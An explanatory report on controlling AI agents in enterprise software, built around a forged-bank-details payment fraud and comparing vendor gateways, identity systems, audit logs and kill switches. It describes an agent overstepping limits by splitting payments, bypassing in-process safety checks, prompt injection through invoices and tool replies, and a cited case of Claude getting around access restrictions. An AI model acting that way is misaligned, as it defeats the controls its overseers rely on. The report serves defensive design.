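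| 4 | It tries to release the €80,000 itself | The token doesn't cover payments, and whoever changed the details may not pay | Refused |
| 5 | The payment agent tries to release the €80,000 | No payment for two days after a change of bank details | Held for two days |
| 6 | The payment agent tries again | Payments above €10,000 need a manager's approval | Held until the manager decides |

The fraud should end at step 3, when the supplier tells the clerk that it hasn't changed banks. The clerk has to call the number already on file, since the one in the email may be the fraudster's. If she skips the call and clicks "confirm", the later rules still give the company two more days and a second reviewer. But the manager at step 6 sees a confirmed account and a genuine invoice and may well approve the payment, in which case the company loses the money even though every rule worked as written.

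An agent can get around the limit of 10,000 euros by splitting a payment. Eight payments of exactly 10,000 euros add up to 80,000, and none of them exceeds the limit. An agent might do this without intending to deceive, because paying in instalments is an obvious next attempt for a program whose task is to get an invoice paid and whose first payment was rejected as too large. A daily limit on total payments to each supplier would prevent this, which is one reason to check requests against the agent's recent history as well as its token.

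Splitting supplier and payment duties between two agents protects less than splitting them between two people, because a second employee judges the request for herself. The payment agent may run on the same model as the supplier agent, read the same forged email and reach the same conclusion, or it may accept whatever the supplier agent passes along. The separation still limits what an attacker can do with one stolen token, but it doesn't provide an independent check, so a person should keep at least one of the two duties when the sum is large.

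### When every permission is valid

The forged email in the example could also deceive a person. Agents are also vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Text in an invoice, a web page or a customer's message can therefore act as an instruction to the agent that reads it. The agent then uses its own genuine token to send whatever request the text led it to make.

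Checks on the form of the data don't catch hostile text inside a tool's reply. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, points out that such text is still well-formed data and breaks no rule of the ordinary operating system. The paper compares it to an attack hidden in a web request, which a firewall lets through if it looks only at network addresses.

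The same difficulty applies to every request in the table, because a permission covers a kind of action and the request doesn't include the reason for the action. SAP recommends a token that covers only what one tool requires. This is an improvement on the clerk's full rights, but a tool for updating suppliers can presumably update any supplier.

The company could issue a narrower token for a single task, such as paying invoice 4471 to the account on file, up to 80,000 euros, before Friday. A hijacked agent could do very little with it. But something other than the agent would have to define each task in advance, and much of the appeal of agents is that nobody has to. A platform can also require evidence, for example by refusing a change of bank details unless a clerk has recorded the phone call. The decision then depends on whether a particular event took place rather than on what the agent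 intended, which the platform can't examine.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

Many developers put safety checks in a library, a package of ready-made code that the agent's program loads when it starts. Before the agent uses a tool, the library compares the request with a list of rules. This takes few resources, and the check can use the email and the conversation as well as the final request.

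The library is also fairly easy to bypass, because it runs in the same process as the agent, so the two share memory and have the same permissions on the machine. If the agent can write and run code, as many can, it may be able to edit the list of rules, send its request without going through the library, or start a second program to which the library isn't attached. An agent could do any of these without malicious intent, since a failed check looks much like any other error and agents try to fix errors.

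Zou and colleagues find this arrangement even in leading products. They cite Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a developer kit separate from Agent 365. According to its documentation, the toolkit governs agents at the application level, and agents share a process with the policy engine. They argue that such checks may inspect what an agent asks a tool to do without controlling what the tool's code then does on the machine. They propose a mandatory layer beneath the agent. Their evidence is a security analysis and a comparison of existing products, which supports the general principle better than it supports their particular design.

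A platform vendor gets much of this benefit without a new operating system. Its gateway runs on other machines, under an account that the agent can't use, and the ledger behind it can refuse any request that hasn't come through the gateway. The 10,000-euro limit will still apply even if the agent rewrites everything on its own side. But this holds only if the gateway is the only way in. If the agent also has an old password that the ledger accepts directly, it can bypass the gateway. The gateway also has less information than the library, because it receives the request without the email. Companies with large sums at stake have good reason to use both the gateway and the library.

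A platform cannot rely on the model alone to refuse, because training models to respect restrictions usually works but sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

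Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and rates them as much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. They came from testing and in-house use, and a list of cases gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate how often an accounts payable agent would do something similar. The cases do show that a leading developer's own model, used by that developer, sometimes tries to get around restrictions. A ledger vendor deals with agents built on many models, some of them altered by people the vendor doesn't know, and can't expect all of them to behave better.

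The link-shortening case also shows that a rule has to check where a request ends up. A limit on which addresses an agent may type fails if a different address leads to the same page, much as a limit on single payments fails if the payer can split a large payment into instalments.

Anthropic has added controls outside the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one, a classifier that runs as a separate program and checks for attempts to break out of a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A ledger could use the same sequence for suspicious payments, but it should apply fixed limits first, because classifiers miss some cases that a fixed limit would stop if someone had foreseen them.

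### Microsoft: identities for agents anywhere

Microsoft pairs Entra Agent ID with Agent 365, which gives administrators one place to list and manage agents, including those from other suppliers.

Every identity in Entra Agent ID comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. According to Microsoft, agents hold no credentials, and the blueprint obtains tokens for them. A thief therefore can't copy a password from an agent's files, though the blueprint's credential becomes more valuable to steal. Rules attached to a blueprint apply to all its agents, and Microsoft notes that disabling the blueprint blocks them all. The manufacturer could have one blueprint for agents that read invoices and another with much stricter rules for agents that handle bank details.

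Agents built outside Microsoft can also have Entra identities. Microsoft gives Amazon's Bedrock service and the automation tool n8n as examples. This makes Entra useful in the common case where an agent runs on one supplier's platform and changes records held by another.

Entra Agent ID is now generally available, meaning Microsoft sells and supports it for normal use, although Microsoft's summary of the release listed the step-by-step form for creating identities as still in preview. Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026 for agents that act on behalf of a user. Microsoft's launch announcement is inconsistent about agents with their own access. The introduction lists agents with their own credentials among the previews, but a table marks those that work behind the scenes as generally available and only those that take part in team workflows as a preview. A company that wanted to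 run an overnight payment agent would have had to ask Microsoft whether support for it was still in preview.

Several features that bear on the harder cases were also previews or promises at launch:

- automatic lists of agents running in Amazon's and Google's clouds
- discovery of agents that employees have installed on Windows machines, starting with the open-source agent OpenClaw
- blocking a coding agent while it runs if it behaves maliciously, due as a preview in June
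- cloud PCs on which agents can use ordinary applications under their own identity, in the United States only

The cloud PCs and the discovery of agents on employees' machines would both help with agents that work through the screen. Controls on network traffic from agents on employees' machines were generally available at launch.

Most of these protections have to be bought and configured. Agent 365 costs 15 dollars per user per month, or comes with Microsoft's E7 subscription. According to Microsoft's list of prerequisites, Conditional Access, the set of access rules in Entra, requires a premium licence and an administrator to set it up. There are ready-made templates, including one that blocks agents Microsoft rates as high risk. Because Entra controls sign-ins and tokens, the ledger still has to enforce the two-day wait and the 10,000-euro limit.

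### Workday: two permissions for one action

In Workday, the equivalent of the payment fraud is a request to change the account that receives an employee's salary. Workday has announced that its Agent System of Record, a registry of agents with controls attached, is generally available. Workday's *2026R1* release review presents it alongside an Agent Gateway and an analytics tool for tracking what agents do.

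After an administrator configures an agent, the platform automatically creates an account for it, called an Agent System User, so a customer can't easily end up with agents that share a login. The next step depends on whether the agent is a delegate agent, which acts for a particular employee, or an ambient agent, which runs on a schedule or when an event triggers it.

For a delegate agent, Workday applies the overlap rule in two steps. It first checks whether the employee belongs to a group that may use the agent, then whether she belongs to a group that may use the underlying tool. Workday states that the action succeeds only if she passes both checks. For example, a clerk who may use the payroll agent but may not change bank details herself can't get the agent to change them for her. *Agent Security and Compliance*, a set of unofficial notes on the product, describes the result as the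 intersection of the user's permissions and the agent's allowed skills.

Ambient agents skip the first step because there is no employee to check. According to the same notes, they rely only on their own permissions, so those permissions deserve the closest review. Workday recommends a report that lists the security policies behind each of an agent's skills, but leaves running it to the customer. Workday's audit log distinguishes ambient agents acting alone from delegate agents acting for someone. Customers can access the registry without an additional product, but registering and using agents in production has further requirements.

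Of the three systems, Workday's comes closest to having the important check on by default, because it runs the two-step test on every delegate request. However, the protection depends on how well the company defines its groups. If half the staff are in a group with access to payroll tools, the test will pass all of them.

### SAP: a gateway in front of the ledger

SAP's MCP Gateway is part of Integration Suite, its product for connecting systems. The gateway turns a company's existing APIs into MCP tools, and every call to those tools passes through it. A developer registers an agent and subscribes it to a set of tools, and the agent receives credentials for those tools only. SAP says the gateway's features include authentication, rate limits, blocking by network address and protection against harmful content in requests. The consultancy ArchLynk dates general availability to the second quarter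 of 2026.

The gateway can cover SAP software in the cloud and on the servers that many SAP customers still run themselves. Agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can reach SAP through this gateway for now, because a separate Agent Gateway, meant for agents that hand tasks to each other, was not yet generally available according to SAP's guide.

SAP's July roadmap still listed as planned a feature that passes the caller's identity through the gateway to the system behind it (SAP, 2026). Until that works, the gateway in the payment example can distinguish the supplier agent from the payment agent, but the ledger may receive both agents' requests under the same technical account and be unable to enforce its segregation-of-duties rule between them. The manufacturer could work around this by giving each agent its own connection to the ledger or by enforcing the rule at the gateway. The roadmap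 also included bringing other vendors' MCP servers under the gateway's control.

Customers may instead run their own MCP server and connect it to SAP's APIs, but the contract terms require them to use an architecture SAP endorses. They are then responsible for security, including token exchange, logging and input checks. SAP warns that an agent connected directly to raw transaction APIs runs a significant risk of making wrong bookings, because MCP standardises the connection but adds no information about what the data means. SAP has a commercial interest in this warning, since the alternative it recommends is its own product. The warning is still sound, because a valid token does not stop an agent from confusing two suppliers with similar names and paying the wrong one.

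What comes with each product, and what is left to the customer, differs enough to set side by side:

| Product | Works without further rules | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 with Entra Agent ID | Agents inherit whatever rules their blueprint has | Buying licences, keeping sponsors current, writing access rules |
| Workday Agent System of Record | A separate account for each configured agent; the two-step check for delegate agents | Deciding who is in each group; limiting ambient agents |
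| SAP MCP Gateway | Credentials limited to the tools an agent subscribes to | Choosing which APIs become tools; registering agents; closing other routes to the ledger |

### Flaws in the vendors' own agents

Vendors' own agents have had serious security flaws. Between June 2025 and January 2026, security firms disclosed one in Microsoft's agents, one in Salesforce's and one in ServiceNow's. All three scored above 9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale on which 9 or higher is critical.

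| Product | Disclosed | Score | Exposure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | 9.3 | Email, files and chats that the assistant could read, without any click by the victim | Microsoft repaired its own servers, and customers had nothing to install |
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | 9.4 | Customer and sales records at companies that used a particular feature for collecting sales leads | Salesforce restricted agents' outgoing links to approved addresses |
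| ServiceNow's AI agents | January 2026 | 9.3 | An outsider without a login could pose as an employee and use agents with that employee's rights | ServiceNow had updated most hosted customers in October 2025; customers on their own servers had to install the update |

Aim Security found the flaw in Copilot, and Noma Security found the one in Agentforce. In both cases, hostile text misdirected an agent into leaking data it was authorized to read. Registering the agent and giving it a narrow token would have reduced the amount of data at risk but would not have prevented the leak. Salesforce's fix limits where data can go, so it works even when hostile text has misdirected the agent.

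The flaw that the security firm AppOmni found in ServiceNow's software was worse for this proposal because it was in the identification step. Once the platform had accepted an outsider as an employee, its later checks worked as designed but treated the outsider as that employee. Microsoft said the Copilot flaw had affected no customers, and ServiceNow knew of no attacks that had used the flaw in its agents.

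Vendors don't fix every weakness. In November 2025, AppOmni reported that ServiceNow's default settings let agents enlist one another, which could allow a misdirected agent to do more than its owner expected. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation, leaving each customer to change the settings.

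## How can a platform record what agents did, and stop them?

Some harmful requests will pass every check, such as a payment to a fraudster's account that a clerk has wrongly confirmed. The company then needs a record of what its agents did and a way to stop them before they do more.

### What a useful record contains

If the clerk confirmed the supplier's new bank details without phoning, and the company's treasurer approved the payment two days later, eight fields would show who did what.

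| Field | Change of bank details | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Supplier agent | Payment agent |
| Owner | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Person acted for | None, because the agent runs unattended | None |
| Request | Replace the supplier's account number | Release €80,000 against an open invoice |
| Data touched | The old and new account numbers | The invoice and the new account number |
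| Rule applied | A person must confirm new bank details | Two-day wait, then a manager's approval above €10,000 |
| Result | Held, then allowed | Held, then paid |
| Approver | The clerk, with no phone call on file | The treasurer |

Each entry also needs a time, and a shared case number would let an auditor connect the two. The old account number is included because someone will have to restore it. The last row is the most useful for preventing a repeat because it shows that the clerk skipped the call.

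The first field can be the hardest to fill in correctly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agent products and found that six explicitly use the browser labels and home or local network addresses of ordinary human visitors. Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that the receiving site can verify where they came from.

The forged email does not appear in either entry because the ledger vendor does not receive an outside agent's reasoning or its steps in other systems. A native agent's record can include the reasoning its model writes out, but this is weaker evidence than the record of the action because the model can leave out something that influenced its decision.

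### Joining the records of several systems

OpenTelemetry is an open format for recording the steps of a job that runs across several systems. The record of one job is called a trace, and it contains a span for each step. Each span records when the step started and ended, along with details such as which tool the agent called. All the spans in a trace share an ID number, and each one identifies the step that led to it. An auditor could start from the wrong account number in the ledger and follow the spans back to the model's decision and then to the email.

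This works only if every system records its own steps, passes the trace number to the next system and shares the result. If the email system doesn't take part, the trace starts too late to include the forgery. A developer can also leave the text of prompts out of the spans, for privacy or to save storage. An auditor can then see that the model made a decision but not the text it was given.

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower is a product for managing all of a company's agents, including those from other vendors, so it is a good test of how much vendors share in practice. *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) lists ServiceNow's five steps as discover, observe, govern, secure and measure. Discovering an agent means learning that it exists and perhaps who owns it, while observing it means tracking its actions as it works. Neither gives ServiceNow control, which requires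 the power to refuse the agent's requests or end its access.

ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, has claimed that his company manages everyone else's agents. Around May 2026 his own vice president for AI platform security, Bhakti Pitre, gave a more modest account in Techzine's *Who will dominate enterprise AI?*:

| Where the agent runs | What ServiceNow could see |
|---|---|
| Managed services in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds | Prompts, reasoning steps, decisions and the amount of text processed |
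| SAP | That an agent exists, but no OpenTelemetry traces |
| Workday | Limited detail, because Workday's own monitoring doesn't use OpenTelemetry and works mainly at the level of the application |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | Traces only after they reach Salesforce's own data store, with no live stream |

The delay at Salesforce is a bigger problem in an emergency than in an audit. An investigator can read the trace the next day, but nobody at ServiceNow can follow an attack as it happens. All three vendors are building their own monitoring products, which gives them a commercial reason to limit access.

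ServiceNow has since gone from 30 enterprise connectors for discovery in May to more than 400 by October (Gillin, 2026, *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*). More connectors will let it find more agents, but not obtain traces that other vendors don't share. SAP had announced that Joule would support OpenTelemetry later in 2026, which would fill the largest gap in the table. In November, Frontier's *ServiceNow’s AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026) reported an alliance of 11 members, including OpenAI, the payments company Stripe and Amazon's cloud business. ServiceNow could already observe agents in detail on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon's membership does little to open the closed platforms.

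ServiceNow controls agents through a gateway between them and the tools they call over MCP. The gateway can block a request without needing a trace from the other vendor, but only if the company routes its agents through it. An agent that works entirely inside Workday does not pass through the gateway.

In October ServiceNow added AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's owner, permitted actions and accessible systems. Gillin describes a demonstration in which another supplier's customer service agent was allowed to refund up to $25. An $18 refund went through, and the platform rejected one for $40. The demonstration shows that ServiceNow can enforce a limit on an outside agent that a customer has connected and configured, but not that SAP or Workday would check the credential on requests to their own software.

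### Who reads the logs

A log of agents' work is also partly a log of employees' work. The "person acted for" field shows which employees use an agent, how often and at what hours. The prompts may reveal far more. An employee might ask the personnel agent how sick leave affects her pay, or how to complain about her manager, and an administrator who can read full traces could read both questions. ServiceNow's October release also tracks AI spending by user and department, which helps with budgets but could easily be used to rank staff.

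Records of an agent's actions may be accessible to the company's administrators and auditors, the agent's owner, the platform vendor's support staff, and a monitoring company such as ServiceNow. The vendor may also hold details that the customer can't see. After a theft of data from Salesforce customers in August 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised the victims to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the thieves had run.

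Unless the law requires more, it would be sensible to give auditors the eight fields for every action and keep prompts and reasoning in a separate store that only investigators can open. The fields are enough to show an auditor that the clerk skipped the phone call, so the auditor doesn't have to read anyone's questions about sick leave. Employees sometimes paste passwords into their requests, so keeping less text also leaves less for an attacker to steal.

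### Four ways to stop an agent

A kill switch immediately stops an agent or cuts off its access. A platform vendor can usually only cut off an outside agent's access. It can do this at several levels, but none of them undoes what the agent has already done.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | What people must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | That action | The agent, which may try another way | Any earlier steps of the half-finished task |
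| Revoke a token | Requests with that token | The agent, which may be able to get a new token | Changes made before the revocation |
| Suspend one agent | All of its access to the platform | Other agents it has given work to, and payments already scheduled | Its past changes and unfinished work |
| Cut off a developer's product for all customers | Every copy of the product on that platform | The product's access to other platforms | Past changes at each affected customer, and every customer's connection |

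Many programs hold a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which they use to obtain the next access token. If an administrator revokes only the access token, the agent may get a new one within seconds and keep working.

A revoked access token can keep working until it expires. Many platforms accept tokens signed by the identity service, and the ledger checks the signature and expiry time without contacting that service again. This is fast, but it doesn't detect revocation. Checking every request with the identity service would detect it, but would slow each request and make the ledger dependent on that service. A reasonable compromise is to check only risky requests this way, such as changes to bank details.

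Pitre told Techzine that ServiceNow's kill switch was on the roadmap but not fully ready, and that an agent with active tokens would continue until they expired. In July, McDermott said the company had a kill switch for rogue agents (Moore, 2026, *We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue*). By October, according to Gillin, an organisation could pause an agent by revoking its session tokens, restrict it to approved tools, or deactivate it by revoking its credentials. Anyone who restored the agent had to record an explanation.

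Pitre argues for this graduated approach because business processes depend on agents. She suggests pausing an agent that has merely stopped producing results. Her example of when to shut an agent down is one that is authorized to give 10% discounts but starts giving 100% after a prompt injection. But a fixed 10% limit in the sales software would have blocked the first excessive discount, before anyone needed a kill switch. Stopping the agent is more valuable when each action looks legitimate and the problem is visible only in the total.

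Stopping the program itself requires control over the machine it runs on. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. ServiceNow has linked AI Passport to that platform. Together, they could stop an agent and cut off its access, but only if a company chooses to run the agent on NVIDIA's platform.

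### How much damage a delay allows

The number of wrong changes depends on how fast the agent works, how long people take to notice and how long its access lasts after that:

changes = changes per minute × (minutes to detection + minutes until access ends)

Suppose the manufacturer's supplier agent starts writing wrong account numbers into supplier files at 20 a minute, and the finance department notices after 15 minutes. If the platform ends the agent's access immediately, the agent has made 20 × 15 = 300 wrong changes. If the agent has just received a one-hour token that the platform can't cancel, it continues for another 60 minutes and makes 20 × 75 = 1,500. On average, a one-hour token would have about half an hour left, for a total of about 900 wrong changes. The rate is plausible, since a staged attack on a pricing agent described in Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise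 AI With Vision of Managing Everything* involved 1,847 requests in two hours, or about 15 a minute.

If a clerk needs two minutes to correct each file, 300 wrong changes take ten hours to repair and 1,500 take fifty. With the old account numbers in the log, a program could restore most of them in minutes.

The manufacturer could reduce the worst case from 1,500 changes to 400 by using tokens that last five minutes. A limit of five changes a minute would reduce it to 375, even with the one-hour token. The most effective rule is probably to pause the agent automatically after, say, 50 changes of bank details in a day, since that works even if nobody is watching. Few companies need to change 50 suppliers' accounts in a day, and a manager can lift the limit for an afternoon when one does.

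### The Drift integration, August 2025

Salesforce and the software company Salesloft had to use the broadest of these controls in August 2025. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that talks to potential customers on a company's website. A connector copies what these visitors say about themselves into the company's Salesforce records (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce and used them to download customers' data. The requests Salesforce received carried valid tokens for a product its customers had approved.

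Larsen and colleagues, investigators at Google, give the dates of the thefts and the revocation. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach and OAuth Token* (2025) covers the earlier break-in, and the security company Field Effect reports when Salesloft confirmed the breach.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers enter Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps its program code. They later steal tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
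| 8 August | First known theft from Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce customers |
| 19 August | Salesloft confirms the breach |
| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes all of Drift's access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its marketplace |
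| 28 August | Google's investigators confirm the email theft, and Google announces that it has revoked the email tokens |

The revocation came within about a day of the confirmation and covered every customer at once. But it came twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so the thieves may already have had what they wanted. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations in Massive Salesforce Data* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected. They included Workday and the internet company Fastly, which lost customers' contact details and the subjects and descriptions of support cases, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

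Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. Revoking Drift's tokens couldn't cancel a password that a customer had typed into a support case, so companies had to search their records and replace each exposed credential themselves.

The stop also disrupted business for every Drift customer, including those that had nothing stolen. Each lost its connection to Salesforce and would have to authorise it again before chats on its website could update its records. Field Effect reports that Salesforce then disabled all integrations with Salesloft's products. Companies can manage without a marketing chatbot for a few weeks, but a ledger vendor that cut off a widely used payments agent would delay payment of wages and suppliers' invoices, so it would probably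 hesitate for longer and want stronger evidence.

Salesforce could probably have noticed the suspicious requests earlier. Some came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". An established marketing company has little reason to connect its software through Tor. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused at least the Tor requests. Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core software, but they advised customers to shorten the session time limit.

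The logs worked better than the alarms. The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but this didn't affect the logs. The equivalent precaution for agents is to store the log where no agent's token can change it.

### A halt in 35 seconds

AI developers have the same problem with models they are still testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In 35 seconds, the supplier agent in the calculation would make about 12 more wrong changes after the first 300.

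凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. A monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. Signed tokens cause delays in a ledger for a similar reason.

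OpenAI can do this because it runs the models, the monitoring and the machines itself. A ledger vendor has similar control over its own gateway, but not over an agent on a customer's computer. The 35 seconds also start only when a person or system decides to intervene. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus* (Olivier, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures after an alert failed to produce the expected stop.

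If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to their models until it is working again. That is a good rule for research, where a lost afternoon costs money but harms nobody outside the company. If a ledger used the same rule, a fault in the agent registry could stop payroll. A vendor could limit the rule to agents' riskiest requests and let people keep working through their own logins.

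### What vendors publish about monitoring and stopping

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these controls across products. It covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents, including products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to carry out tasks with limited human involvement, be publicly available and be usable for general purposes without programming. It also had either to have attracted substantial public interest or to come from a major developer, for example one worth at least a billion dollars.

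Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other annotator checked every entry. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, but didn't test how the agents behave. The results therefore describe what companies disclose, and a product may have controls that its maker hasn't documented. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

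Ten products showed an agent's reasoning and a detailed trace of its actions, while six summarised the reasoning but gave no detailed trace of tool use. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many of the enterprise products, it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

Stop controls were more common, with documented ways to pause or stop an agent in 20 of the 30 products. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Three of these four are enterprise products. Some enterprise platforms only allowed users to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the manufacturer would have to halt all its genuine payments to stop one faulty agent, and the person deciding might well wait too long.

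Disclosure about safety was worse. The index has eight fields per product for safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 fields across all products had no public information.

| Type of product | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |

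Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. They publish certificates for how they protect data, which are useful to buyers but don't show how often an agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Across the whole index, 25 of the 30 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

The index describes products as of 31 December 2025, before Microsoft released Agent 365 and ServiceNow introduced separate controls for pausing, restricting and deactivating agents. So its counts for stop controls are probably too low for enterprise products today. But new controls don't make up for missing test results. A buyer would need to know how long each vendor's stop takes under real conditions, including how long any tokens the agent still holds remain valid.

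## What rules have software vendors already set for outside agents?

Controls on outside agents only help if customers have to use them, and vendors require this in their terms. SAP has gone furthest, with an April 2026 API policy that forbids outside agents from using its APIs except through routes SAP endorses. In 2025, Salesforce restricted the copying of messages from Slack, its workplace chat service, and it now plans to register outside agents and charge for some of their use. These rules mostly govern how an agent connects, what data it may keep and what the customer pays. They do little to limit what an agent may do once connected, for example with a supplier's bank account.

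### What SAP's policy forbids

The policy is about a page long, and SAP treats it as part of the documentation for each of its products. Customers may use SAP's published APIs, which SAP lists on its Business Accelerator Hub website or in product documentation, for the purposes described there. They need permission to use any other SAP API.

In section 2.2.2, SAP prohibits using its APIs, except through routes it endorses, to extract or copy data on a large scale or to connect generative, partly autonomous or fully autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls".

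The manufacturer's accounts payable agent fits this description because it chooses for itself each call it makes to look up a supplier, overwrite the account number and release a payment. A nightly program that posts invoices in an order fixed by a developer does not fit. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at one category of AI behaviour rather than at AI in general. That category is wide, though, because the word "or" means the clause also covers a language model that only carries out a sequence someone else has planned.

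The clause requires an endorsed route whatever the stakes, whether an agent is checking stock levels or paying 80,000 euros. Once an agent uses such a route, the policy sets no payment limit and requires no human approval. Any safety benefit has to come from the controls along the route, such as the separate credentials that SAP's MCP Gateway gives each agent.

SAP may monitor API use, and it may slow, suspend or end access if a customer violates the policy or other documentation. Harm to the customer isn't itself a violation, so an agent that connects by an endorsed route and pays a fraudster has probably broken no rule. SAP separately forbids API use that puts the system's security at risk, which might cover a hijacked agent.

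The policy also bans using intermediary services, custom code, proxies, gateways or "impersonation techniques" to circumvent it. Without this ban, a developer could route an agent's requests through an ordinary integration program so that they looked to SAP like the program's usual traffic.

Data exports that the law expressly requires are exempt, for example when a customer switches to another vendor or has to keep records. The manufacturer could still demand its supplier file if it left SAP, but it would not gain a general right to send an outside agent to fetch the file.

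### SAP's reasons

The reason SAP stresses most for its API policy is traffic. In its slides on the policy, SAP says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a June webinar report from the American user group ASUG, cites Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP. He said agents that lack context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls. In some products, he added, SAP had to slow down certain customers because their traffic was degrading the service for others on the same system.

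This is a real problem, but SAP's published evidence doesn't show how much of it comes from customers' own agents. One chart in the slides appears to track five AI bots that fetch data in bursts for training and for looking up facts, which is more like web crawling than paying invoices. Vendors can already control heavy traffic with rate limits, which apply to any program that makes too many calls. A rate limit would stop a fast agent and let a slow one through, whereas section 2.2.2 requires both to change their route. The traffic problem therefore explains SAP's power to slow customers down much better than it explains a special rule for agents.

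Security is a stronger argument for a rule about which routes agents may use. SAP warns of "shadow agents", which employees connect without the company's knowledge. Anirban Majumdar, head of the SAP chief technology officer's office, makes the wider security case in an SAP-sponsored VentureBeat article. In the week SAP published the policy, attackers compromised software packages that developers use with SAP's products. Majumdar also cites research in which most of the MCP servers examined had long-lived credentials or identifiable security problems. A badly built server can leak a valid token to a thief, and a rate limit wouldn't stop the thief from making one large payment.

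Majumdar's efficiency figures are less relevant. He describes a query about an employee's manager and colleagues that used 565,000 tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, over a standard MCP connection. The same query used 80,000 tokens with software that supplied business context, cutting the cost from $1.70 to $0.24. That saving is a good reason for a customer to choose SAP's route but a weak reason to forbid the other one, since the customer pays the difference.

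SAP's rules are also meant to protect the design of its software, which has little to do with safety. An agent that follows a sales order through delivery, billing and the ledger learns how SAP has organised these business concepts, and Majumdar argues that access to a customer's data has never included a right to extract that structure. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* quotes SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, as saying on an earnings call that SAP won't charge customers for access to their own data but will protect the know-how in its software.

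### The routes that remain open

SAP says customers may use any third-party AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture based on A2A or MCP. Customers can do so in three main ways.

- The outside agent hands its task to one of SAP's own Joule agents over A2A. SAP prefers this because its agents already know how the records fit together.
- The outside agent calls tools through SAP's MCP Gateway, which comes with the two higher editions of Integration Suite.
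- The customer runs another company's MCP server, or its own, at what Momm called "their own risk".

SAP added the last option after publishing the policy. It addresses part of the complaint about lock-in by giving customers freedom of choice, but it also permits the kind of connection that SAP warns against on security grounds. With this option, SAP gives up much of its ability to ensure that agents connect with separate identities and narrow permissions.

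SAP dates its policy on outside agents to 27 April 2026, before some of the routes for those agents existed. It began rolling out the MCP Gateway on 30 June, when about 20 customers had tried it and none was yet live on the released version. The A2A gateway was still to come. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reported at the end of October that SAP had made its AI platform generally available, including agent orchestration and integration. Asked about agents from other vendors, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, pointed to the agent gateway and promised full interoperability.

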